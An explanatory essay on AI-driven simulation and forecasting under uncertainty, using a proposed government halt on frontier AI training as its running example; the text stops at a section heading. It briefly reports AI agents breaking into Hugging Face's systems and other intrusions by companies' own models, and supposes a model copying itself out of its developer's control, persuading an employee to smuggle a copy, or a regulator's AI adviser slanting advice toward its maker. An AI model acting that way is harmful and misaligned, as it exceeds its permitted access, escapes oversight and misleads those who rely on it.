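# AI simulation as a guide to strategy on new technologies, and its limits

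## Planning for a technology without precedent

Simulation means running a model of a situation forward to see what could follow from a choice. A computer can run the model with numbers, or people can act it out by playing the roles of those involved. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, argue and answer questions, can now play these roles too. Armed forces, health agencies and companies have long used simulation to prepare for events they could not rehearse in real life. It appeals most to people who must make decisions about something before they have any experience of it, as governments must with advanced AI.

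### What makes a technology strategically new

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened in the past. An insurer pricing motor cover, for example, can use last year's accidents. A government deciding how to treat AI systems that can build their own successors has no such record, because no government has made that decision before and seen the result. According to Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, base rates help least with some of the most important questions.

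Comparable cases are scarce as well. Planners draw comparisons with nuclear weapons, aviation or the internet, but each differs from the new technology in some way that might matter. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his accounts of how superhuman AI might develop, made a similar point about economics in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said economists forecast recessions poorly partly because they have only one history to learn from, and the economies within it are linked by trade. They would learn far more if they could observe billions of planets with different economies.

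Trial and error, the usual way to learn, also works badly here because some choices are hard to reverse. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Political commitments can be just as hard to reverse. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that tools for making binding commitments could lead humanity to lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them well. Waiting for more information has drawbacks too, since AI systems only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability when progress is rapid.

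### A halt that depends on a warning sign

The running example, which has all of these features, is whether a government should commit now to halting the training of the most capable AI models when a defined warning sign appears. The sign might be a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. The government would commit by passing a law or signing a treaty that makes the halt automatic or nearly so.

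In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) on its newest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after intrusions by its own models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training its next model.

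Each company made those decisions for itself, after the event, and could end the pause when it chose. Anthropic distinguishes this kind of pacing, in which one firm puts safety before speed, from pacing across the whole field, which requires government and industry to coordinate and which outsiders should be able to verify. A government's advance commitment falls under field-wide pacing.

Proposals put to the US Congress in 2026, none of which has passed, come close to such a commitment but don't match it. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident but would not require it to. A draft bill from Anthropic has a numerical trigger. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could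 block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The trigger applies only to release, not to training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would act without waiting for any warning sign. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place.

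The Kill Switch bill also shows how hard it is to define a sign in advance. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill as worded would therefore probably not have covered the event that prompted it.

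Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training larger models. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause would help most once AI has begun to automate AI research, because having six months for safety work then, instead of perhaps two, could make an enormous difference. An early voluntary pause may make people less willing to pause later, and it gives an advantage to the companies and countries that worry least. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. A commitment to pause when a warning sign appears is one way to aim for the later, more valuable pause while reaching political agreement early. Whether it would work depends on things nobody has observed. The sign might come too late, or developers might learn to train in ways that avoid triggering it. Rival states might join the pause or use it to catch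 up.

These are all cases of strategic uncertainty, which here means any uncertainty that affects which plan is best. Some writers use the term more narrowly, for uncertainty about what other actors will do.

### Simulation, forecast, scenario and wargame

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable. The halt makes it easier to keep them apart.

- A **forecast** is a statement of how likely an outcome is. "If this government halts training, there is a 30% chance that a second government does the same within three months" is a forecast.
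- A **scenario** is a described course of events that could happen, with no claim about how likely it is. In one scenario the sign appears in March, the government orders the halt, two companies move their work abroad, and in June the government gives up.
- A **simulation** generates courses of events from a model. An analyst might write a program with assumed figures for how fast rivals catch up during a halt, then run it a thousand times with different figures.
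- A **wargame** is a simulation in which players take the roles of opposed actors and their decisions drive events. One team plays the government, another a rival state, a third an AI company. A referee, whom some writers call the adjudicator or game master, decides what follows from their moves.

Forethought distinguishes forecasting, which estimates what will probably happen, from scenario planning, which explores what might happen and what would drive the different outcomes.

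An analyst can easily mistake a fact about the program for a forecast. Suppose that a second government joins the halt in 300 of the analyst's thousand runs. The 30% figure describes how the program behaves. To use it as a forecast, the analyst must also assume that real events would turn out in roughly the same proportions as the runs. Nothing in the thousand runs supports that assumption, and ten thousand runs would not support it either.

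### The jobs AI can do

In one sketch, of a service called "scenario planning on tap", Forethought divides a simulation into steps and assigns nearly all of them to AI. The user types in a situation and a proposed action. The example is California leaving the United States, but the halt would work as well.

The AI system first builds the model. It fills in missing details, and for each one the user can pick an option, write another, or ask the system to try several. It then identifies the actors and forces that matter, doing background research where needed. For the halt, these might include the government, three or four AI companies, a rival state and the supply of chips. If part of the situation can be calculated, as chip supply can, the system could add a mathematical model of it.

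Next, AI systems play the actors. At each time step, every simulated actor states its decision, as a human player would in a role-playing game. Another AI system acts as referee and judges how much effect each decision has, given the other decisions and background forces. For example, if the simulated rival state announces that it will ignore the halt and double its own training, the referee decides whether it has enough chips to do so, and every later step builds on that ruling.

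The service would repeat the whole exercise hundreds of times, and an AI system would then analyse the runs for patterns, points where a small change swings the outcome, and rare sequences of events with very large effects. Finally, the system would advise the user, who could ask what would have happened under a different action. It would answer from the existing runs or start new ones.

People can do any of these jobs instead. Human officials might play the government while AI systems play everyone else, or an AI system might only sort the notes from a wargame between people. Who does which job matters when judging the results, because an AI system that plays a convincing trade minister may still be a poor judge of what a trade embargo does.

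### Shulman's account of COVID-19

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman used a past disaster, the COVID-19 pandemic, to illustrate what AI advice might do for governments. He started before the pandemic began and asked at each stage what leaders would have done with AI advisers they trusted.

Before COVID-19, public health researchers knew that pandemics recur and that coronaviruses were a likely source. Shulman put the damage from the pandemic at more than $10 trillion, which would have justified spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention. Part of that money could have funded surveillance able to detect the new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials may have held back bad news to protect their careers. An adviser to the national leadership could have read the scattered reports and forecast the cost to the economy and to the party's standing.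 An adviser to the local official could have recommended openness, and following that advice would have given the official a defense against blame.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which it botched. Shulman imagined an adviser that could show the president how the delay would damage his chances of re-election, giving him a reason to overrule the agency. He thought that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccines before trials had finished, deserved at least ten times its budget, and that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for each dollar they saved. He also thought that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have started vaccination months earlier. An adviser could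 have identified in advance the rules and committees that would obstruct them.

Much of the advice Shulman describes compares the consequences of one choice with those of another, as a simulation does, though he writes of advisers and forecasts and does not mention simulation itself. The rest of the benefit is political. A leader who follows advice that everyone can see and believes to be honest can point to it if things go wrong, and a leader who ignores it looks worse.

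Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, put a sceptic's objections to Shulman. The first was that some social questions may have no answer until somebody runs the experiment. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so skill must make some difference. Wiblin then raised the objection that people may distrust even an adviser with an excellent record. Shulman answered that leaders could rely on systems their own allies had built or checked, without first persuading everyone else. The last objection was that opposition politicians might use their own advisers to slow the vaccine down. Shulman thought that if even 5% of voters took honest assessments seriously and switched sides because of them, the political effect could be enormous.

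All this is a thought experiment, and Shulman wrote it knowing how the pandemic went. It also concerns a danger with a long record, so he could argue from the yearly chance of a pandemic. Nobody can work out a yearly chance from past cases for the first AI system to escape human control.

### The case for AI simulation as four premises

Neither Forethought nor Shulman sets out a formal argument for AI simulation. The four premises below are a reconstruction from their writing and interviews.

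1. Decisions about new technology often go wrong because people examine too few futures and options, or examine them with bias.
2. AI makes it cheap to examine many more.
3. What AI simulations produce is informative about the real world.
4. Decision-makers can tell good output from bad, and act on it.

If all four premises hold, AI simulation should improve decisions about new technology. The premises depend on one another. A ministry gains nothing from a thousand cheap simulations if the results are misleading, or if it cannot tell which ones are.

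The first premise is that people consider too few options and rely on biased estimates. Forethought argues that people handle novel challenges better when they can see them coming and have good ideas about what to do. A government that compares only "halt" and "no halt" never looks at the options in between. Phillips reported that OpenAI's leaders proposed one in November 2026, a rule requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Shulman puts more weight on bias. When the best estimate is that a claim is 70% likely to be true, people with an interest in it tend to act as though it were certain, and their opponents as though it were false. He told 80,000 Hours that one can trace quite systematically how having unbiased estimates at every step would have reduced policy failures.

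The second premise concerns the time and money that scenario planning takes. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* that scenario planning as organisations have practised it for decades can take too much of both, and they bring AI into the process to speed it up. Forethought attributes the expense to workshops and hours of expert time, and holds that language models can already write plausible narratives, simulate actors' decisions and run many scenarios cheaply. It expects this "abundant cognition" to make practical some strategies that once took too much labour, such as searching a large range of possible agreements and working out what each potential coalition would think of them. For the halt, analysts could draft fifty wordings of the warning sign and play each one against six responses by rival states, making 300 games, far more than a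 team of officials could play.

How strong a form of the third premise is needed depends on what the user wants. An official who asks whether the planners have overlooked some response to a halt needs only a plausible story that nobody had thought of. Forethought is describing this modest use when it says that a tool could be valuable even without strong validation, because scenario planning has always been about stretching people's thinking. To learn whether the halt is better than no halt, the official needs simulated consequences that resemble the real ones closely enough to rank the two plans. The service in the sketch would report how likely the key outcomes are, which requires the stronger form of the premise. Shulman hopes that AI systems can earn confidence on questions with known answers and then apply the same rules of reasoning to harder ones.

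Shulman calls the fourth premise, or something close to it, a potential "linchpin". Different parties must be able to trust that an AI system is honest, and to check this for themselves or through people they trust. Forethought also calls trust the central challenge and would like it to be based on a track record. The premise is especially hard to meet in the case of the halt, because a government that wanted advice on whether to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training new models might well have to get it from a model that one of them had built. Shulman raised the same problem in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he imagined a regulator asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that strongly favours the company.

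## Kinds of uncertainty and what more simulation can reduce

Running a simulation more times helps a government only if the extra runs can reduce the uncertainty it faces. A government considering a training halt doesn't know how fast rivals could catch up, whether they would join, or how its own ministers would weigh safety against lost progress. Extra runs do little to reduce any of these uncertainties. Economists and statisticians have argued for a century about how to sort uncertainty, and their distinctions help explain why.

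### Risk, uncertainty and the Bayesian reply

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight separated three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to calculate it from first principles, as with the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. The second is to count past cases, as an insurer does with fires, because the number of buildings that will burn cannot be calculated from first principles. The third is to estimate, which people have to do when there is no valid way to group a case with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, who can estimate the result, and even how likely his estimate is to be right, but has too few similar cases to check either figure.

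Knight used "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for those that rest on an estimate alone. Risk is manageable because similar cases can be grouped. A champagne producer who knows that a steady share of bottles will burst can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A government considering an automatic halt is closer to the manufacturer, because it has no earlier halts to count.

A simulation can produce thousands of halts in an afternoon, but they form a group only inside the program. However, Knight saw the distinction as one of degree. He noted that people often judge an estimate by the past record of the person who made it, even on unrelated matters. Shulman hopes AI forecasters will earn trust in a similar way.

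Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, reply that a person can always assign one. Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, traces this view from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti to Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman, who rejected Knight's distinction. Their best-known argument uses a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose an official thinks it 60% likely that a rival will join the halt and also 60% likely that it won't. The official should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the rival joins, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the official spends £1.20 to get £1 back. To rule out such losses, a person's probabilities must be consistent.

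Kay, an economist, answers that sensible people refuse most bets, partly because whoever offers the bet may know more than they do. They can say "I don't know". This works less well for a government, because not committing to a halt is also a choice. Knight himself granted that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference when someone judges a single decision on its own merits.

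The Bayesian reply therefore succeeds in part, because a government that needs a probability can always produce one. But the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Two advisers might both put the chance of a rival joining at 30%, one after studying hundreds of comparable agreements and the other by guessing. New evidence should usually move the second adviser much further, so a government deciding whether to pay for more analysis needs to know what its estimate is based on.

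### Small worlds and levels of ignorance

Savage put a limit on the theory he did most to establish. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A small table can show the outcome of each act for a good egg and for a rotten one.

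Few decisions are this simple. To apply the method to a whole life, a person would have to list every possible policy and every state of the world, then choose once and for all. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way. People instead work with what he called a small world, a problem simple enough to list the acts and states. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians ignore this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to make every choice.

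A simulation is a small world too, and Savage showed how a small world can mislead someone whose choices are consistent. His theory infers probabilities from the bets a person prefers. The inference goes wrong if the value of the prize depends on the event being bet on. Suppose an official thinks a rival has a 30% chance of joining the halt. A six-month pause is worth 10 points to the official if the rival joins and 2 if it doesn't.

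- A bet that delivers the pause only if the rival joins is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.
- A guaranteed pause is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

An analyst who assumed a pause always had the same value would divide 3 by 4.4 and conclude that the official gave the rival a 68% chance of joining. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled in this way, but he had no practical test for it and called the lack of one "ground for caution".

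Knight's two categories do little to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) offers a scale from complete knowledge to total ignorance, with three levels in between. Statistical uncertainty is the kind that probabilities describe well, such as the failure rate of chips in a data centre. With scenario uncertainty, analysts can list possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is, as with rival states' responses to a halt. With recognised ignorance, analysts know that they don't understand the mechanism, which is arguably the case for how far AI systems could speed up AI research. Analysts can't give an example of their own total ignorance, because people in that state don't know what they are missing.

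Walker and colleagues also ask where in a model the uncertainty lies, such as in its boundaries, structure or numbers. One model can contain statistical uncertainty in one place and ignorance in another. Ignorance can outweigh everything else if it concerns a central part of the model, but it may not matter in a minor part. An analyst who reports only statistical uncertainty assumes that the model has roughly the right form.

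In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use the term "deep uncertainty" for uncertainties that probabilities can't handle, including doubts about a model's structure and cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities. They consider these more important than the kinds probabilities can handle, and quote the analyst Quade's remark that random variation is "among the least of our worries".

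### Eight kinds of uncertainty about the halt

A government with a limited budget for analysis needs to know what would reduce each uncertainty. The eight kinds below group the uncertainties in the halt decision by what would reduce them. Several of the headings come from Walker and colleagues.

1. Sampling error of the simulation is the gap between the result of the runs an analyst has made and the result that endless runs of the same program would give. A second government might join the halt in 30 of the first 100 runs, although the program's long-run figure is 34%.
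2. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a model whose form is right. The analyst may not know how many months a rival would need to catch up.
3. Chance is the variation that would remain even if the model and its numbers were right. The warning sign might happen to appear a week before an election or a week after it.
4. Structural error means that the model has the wrong form, which no choice of numbers repairs. A model might treat computing power as the only source of progress and leave out better algorithms.
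5. Unawareness means having left a possibility off the list altogether. People drafting the warning sign might think of a model copying itself over a network, but never of one persuading an employee to carry the copy out. Once somebody writes that possibility down, they are no longer unaware of it.
6. Other actors' choices are decisions by people or organisations with aims of their own, who may be responding to the plan. A rival state might wait to see whether the halt holds before deciding whether to join.
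7. Effects of the forecast itself arise when people change their behaviour because of a forecast. If the government announces that the warning sign will probably appear in spring, companies may rush to finish training before then.
8. Disagreement about aims can persist even when everyone agrees on what would happen. One minister might accept a year's delay to new medicines in return for a slightly lower risk of losing control of AI, and another might refuse.

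### What ten thousand runs add

Sampling error follows a simple rule. If a program produces some outcome with probability p, the estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the program's long-run figure. If p is 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.5 points after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

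That precision is useful for comparing plans. Suppose the halt succeeds in 50% of runs under one wording of the warning sign and in 52% under another. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to tell the wordings apart. With 10,000 runs of each, it falls to 0.7 points. Larger sets of runs are also more likely to include rare events. If a disastrous sequence occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, 100 runs have less than a 10% chance of including it, while 10,000 runs will almost certainly include it.

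More runs do not correct a bias in the model. Suppose the real chance of success is 42% but the model's estimate settles at 50% over many runs. The bias is then 8 points however many runs the analyst makes. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared sampling error. It falls from 9.4 points after 100 runs to 8.0 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much computing removes less than a sixth of the error.

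The extra runs can even make the result more misleading. If 100 runs give an estimate of 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%, which includes the real figure of 42%. If 10,000 runs give the same estimate, the interval narrows to between 49% and 51%. An official who reads only the intervals would have more reason to doubt the first result, even though the second interval excludes the real figure.

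*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes a version of this problem when language models answer surveys in place of people. Too many simulated answers produce confidence intervals that are too narrow and often miss the true figure for the human population, while too few make the intervals too wide to be useful. The paper's method uses data to choose a number in between, which also indicates how many real respondents the model is worth. A survey researcher can compare simulated answers with human ones, but an analyst of the halt has no real halts to compare with the simulated ones.

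Kay has a broader complaint about Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with randomly drawn numbers. He writes, "Different guesstimates of the same thing do not constitute a probability distribution." He accepts that such runs may show the range of possible outcomes or which numbers matter most. The government could reasonably use a simulation of the halt for either purpose without treating the share of successful runs as a forecast.

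### What better data add

Better data can reduce some of the variation in a model's results, and a standard formula shows how much. Let Y be the outcome, such as how many months the halt lasts, and let θ (theta) stand for the unknown numbers in the model. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ)] + Var(E[Y|θ])

Var means variance, a measure of spread, and E means the average. The total variance of outcomes is the sum of two terms. E[Var(Y|θ)] measures chance, and is the average variance that would remain if the analyst knew θ. Var(E[Y|θ]) measures parameter uncertainty, and is the variance in the expected outcome that comes from not knowing θ.

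Suppose the one unknown is whether public support for the halt is strong or weak, and the analyst thinks these equally likely. The halt lasts 12 months on average with strong support and 4 months with weak support. In both cases its length has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 months, so the chance term is 3² = 9. Each of the two averages is 4 months from the overall average of 8, so the parameter term is 4² = 16. The total variance is 25, so the overall standard deviation is 5 months.

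A good opinion poll could shrink the parameter term. Even if it settled the question completely and that term fell to zero, the standard deviation would only drop from 5 months to 3. More runs would shrink neither term and would only give a more exact estimate of the total variance of 25.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li et al., 2026) illustrates the same split with wind pressing on a building. Longer weather records help engineers better estimate how often strong winds occur, but the wind itself stays random. Engineers call uncertainty due to chance "aleatory" and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge "epistemic".

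The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can move. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. A simple model might treat the date of the warning sign as pure chance. A more detailed one might link it to how often companies test their systems, and an analyst could then investigate part of what the simple model treated as chance.

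The formula applies only within one model, because every average and variance in it comes from that model's probabilities. If the model leaves out the possibility that a new parliament will repeal the halt, both terms could be small even though the forecast of 8 months is badly wrong. An analyst with several models can extend the formula by giving each one a weight and treating the choice between them as part of θ. The result then includes differences among those models but still omits any model that nobody has written.

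### What reduces each kind

Governments can also wait for events or act to change them. Knight's list of ways to deal with uncertainty includes controlling the future as well as predicting it better. A treaty that lets inspectors into data centres, for example, would limit what a rival can do and show other governments what the rival is doing. Waiting often provides information too, but it may arrive after the best time to decide.

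| Kind of uncertainty | More runs | More data | A better model | Waiting or acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of the simulation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Parameter uncertainty | No | Yes | No | Yes, if events reveal the numbers |
| Chance | No | No | Only if it finds a cause for what looked random | Yes, once the outcome is known |
| Structural error | No | Partly, by exposing the error | Yes | Partly, by exposing the error |
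| Unawareness | Only if players can invent moves | Sometimes | Only once somebody thinks of the possibility | Often, but perhaps too late |
| Other actors' choices | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, by watching them or reaching agreements |
| Effects of the forecast itself | No | Partly | Partly, if it includes people's reactions | Yes, by changing who sees the forecast |
| Disagreement about aims | No | No | No | No |

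None of the four remedies reduces disagreement about aims. Ministers can settle the decision by a vote, but the vote may not change what the losing side wants.

A rival state's secret training programme is hard to place in the table. Starting one is another actor's choice, but if the programme already exists, the rival has made that choice and somebody knows about it. For an analyst who has thought of the possibility, the programme's existence is an unknown value in the model, which makes it parameter uncertainty. If the analyst gives it a 20% chance, about 2,000 of 10,000 runs will include a secret programme. The share will still be about 20% in a million runs, so more runs won't show whether the programme exists.

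Intelligence could change that figure. Suppose satellite images would show unusual power use at a remote site in 80% of cases where a programme existed, and in 10% of cases where it didn't. If the images do show it, the chance of a programme rises from 20% to 67%, because (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67. The government is then less certain than before, since 67% is closer to even odds than 20% is. Walker and colleagues warn that new information can increase uncertainty in this way. If the images show nothing unusual, the chance falls to about 5%. Averaged over both results, the images reduce uncertainty.

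The same programme belongs in a different row if nobody has thought of it, or if the model assumes that all large training runs are visible. Intelligence might still reveal it, but the analyst would then have to change the model as well. How the rival responds to the discovery of its programme is a separate uncertainty, and satellite images provide much less evidence about it.

Simulation can still help the government decide whether the intelligence is worth gathering. An analyst can run the model with and without the programme. If the halt does better than no halt in both sets of runs, then as far as the model can be trusted, the government doesn't need to find out whether the programme exists before it commits. If the programme reverses the ranking, the government has a strong reason to look for it first.

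## Comparing plans across many modelled futures

Running a model of the halt with and without a secret programme compares plans in two futures. An analyst can extend the comparison to thousands of futures, which for advanced AI are usually generated by a numerical model of AI progress. The main unknown in most of these models is how much AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it.

### The simplest model of AI speeding up AI research

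The simplest version has two quantities. S is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work developers can get from a fixed stock of chips. R is cumulative research, all the research done so far. Two equations link them:

dR/dt = S

S = R^r

AI systems are assumed to do all the research, and better software lets the same chips run more of them, so research accumulates at a rate, dR/dt, equal to S. The exponent r measures how much software improves as research accumulates. When R doubles, S is multiplied by 2^r, or about 2.3 if r is 1.2 and about 1.7 if r is 0.8.

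Each time S doubles, research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. At the threshold, r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research at twice the speed, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes only 1.78 times as much research, so the doublings get shorter. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much, so the doublings get longer.

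In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand, and the table shows how long they take.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes 1 unit of time | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | 12.3 years |

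At r = 1.2, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 9.2 times as long as the first doubling. Nothing real can double forever, so the equations must stop applying at some point, but they don't indicate where.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains two assumptions behind this kind of model. The model holds the stock of chips constant, which is conservative because more chips would speed up research. But it also treats thinking as the only input to research. If researchers also need chips for experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the number needed, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

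### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all the research, so estimates of r come from data on human researchers. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) interpret the evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

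Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, are less confident. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was very large and the ranges included values below 1. They then used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power, and estimated r at about 0.96.

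Both measures miss some of the effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out part of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill think that including outside research might raise r. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need lowers it. They estimate that about two-thirds of research money is spent on computing power. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, a standard economic formula implies that r falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

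*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an r of about 1, because it takes both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year. It also lists estimates of efficiency growth from 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models to 10 times a year for model development as a whole. With research effort still tripling, these would make r about 0.8 and 2.1. The published evidence is compatible with values from about 0.3 to above 2, a range that includes both runaway acceleration and rapid fading.

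### What published models add

In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research from the start. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, brings automation in gradually. Its formula for research effort contains the term L/(1 − f), where L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When f reaches a half, people can concentrate on the other half, and their labour goes twice as far. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as far. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve, and the model predicts that it will reach 99% in around 2032.

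AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates skills that the simpler models combine. In its first stage, AI takes over coding. The team estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The second stage depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stops accelerating until more chips arrive.

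The team acknowledges that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, one of its members, ran the model with his own numbers and got a median date of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He then moved his personal forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. The model's December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the version published that April. Most of the shift came from a better account of how AI speeds up research, which changed the team's views more than new evidence did.

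Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the rest of the economy. One module turns investment into effective computing power, a second turns computing power into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which pays for more AI. Users can change the assumptions on a website and compare the results. They can also cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation, so GATE is one of the few public tools that can test something close to a halt.

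In *GATE*, a government that froze training would not stop models' abilities from improving, because developers can partly make up for less training by using more computing power each time they run a model. In one worked example, using a hundred times more computing power at this stage improves a model's abilities as much as a training run ten times larger.

However, the model has no rival companies or strategic behaviour. A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise people's consumption over time. The model can estimate how much growth would be lost if everyone obeyed a cap, but not whether anyone would obey it. Even in the optional module for uncertainty about automation, AI eventually automates every task, though the planner may doubt for a while that it will.

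Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up without any growth in human researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set r, the return to research, at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index must then raise research productivity by about 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

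Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower, to see how near the world is to that level. At the time of the older model, evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. They think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

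The conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, r is 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation "very rough", and it can't show whether the world has passed the threshold.

They also explain why an acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times more efficient, total computing needs fall to 50.5% of their original level. Further gains in that process save almost no computing power until the other one improves. Progress might also speed up only in fields where results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and have much less effect on the wider economy.

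### Exploring instead of predicting

A model can look precise even when its authors know little. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from asking five AI company employees to guess. The reader worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

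Steven Bankes, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposed a different way to use such models, called exploratory modelling, in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). He distinguished it from consolidative modelling, which gathers what people know about a system into one model that can stand in for it. When nobody knows enough to build a reliable stand-in, an analyst can still treat each run as an experiment on a set of assumptions. For example, the analyst might simulate a halt with r at 1.2 and the nearest rival nine months behind, then with r at 0.8 and the rival two years behind.

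A forecaster would give each value of r a probability and report the average result. An exploratory modeller tries the whole range of values and checks whether the ranking of plans changes, as with the secret programme. If waiting ranks first only when r is below 0.7, the part of the dispute that matters to the government is whether r is above or below 0.7.

A single run can also reveal a weakness in a plan. For example, the halt might backfire under plausible assumptions because training moves to a country with weaker safeguards. The government can learn this without knowing how likely those assumptions are.

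### Robust decision making, step by step

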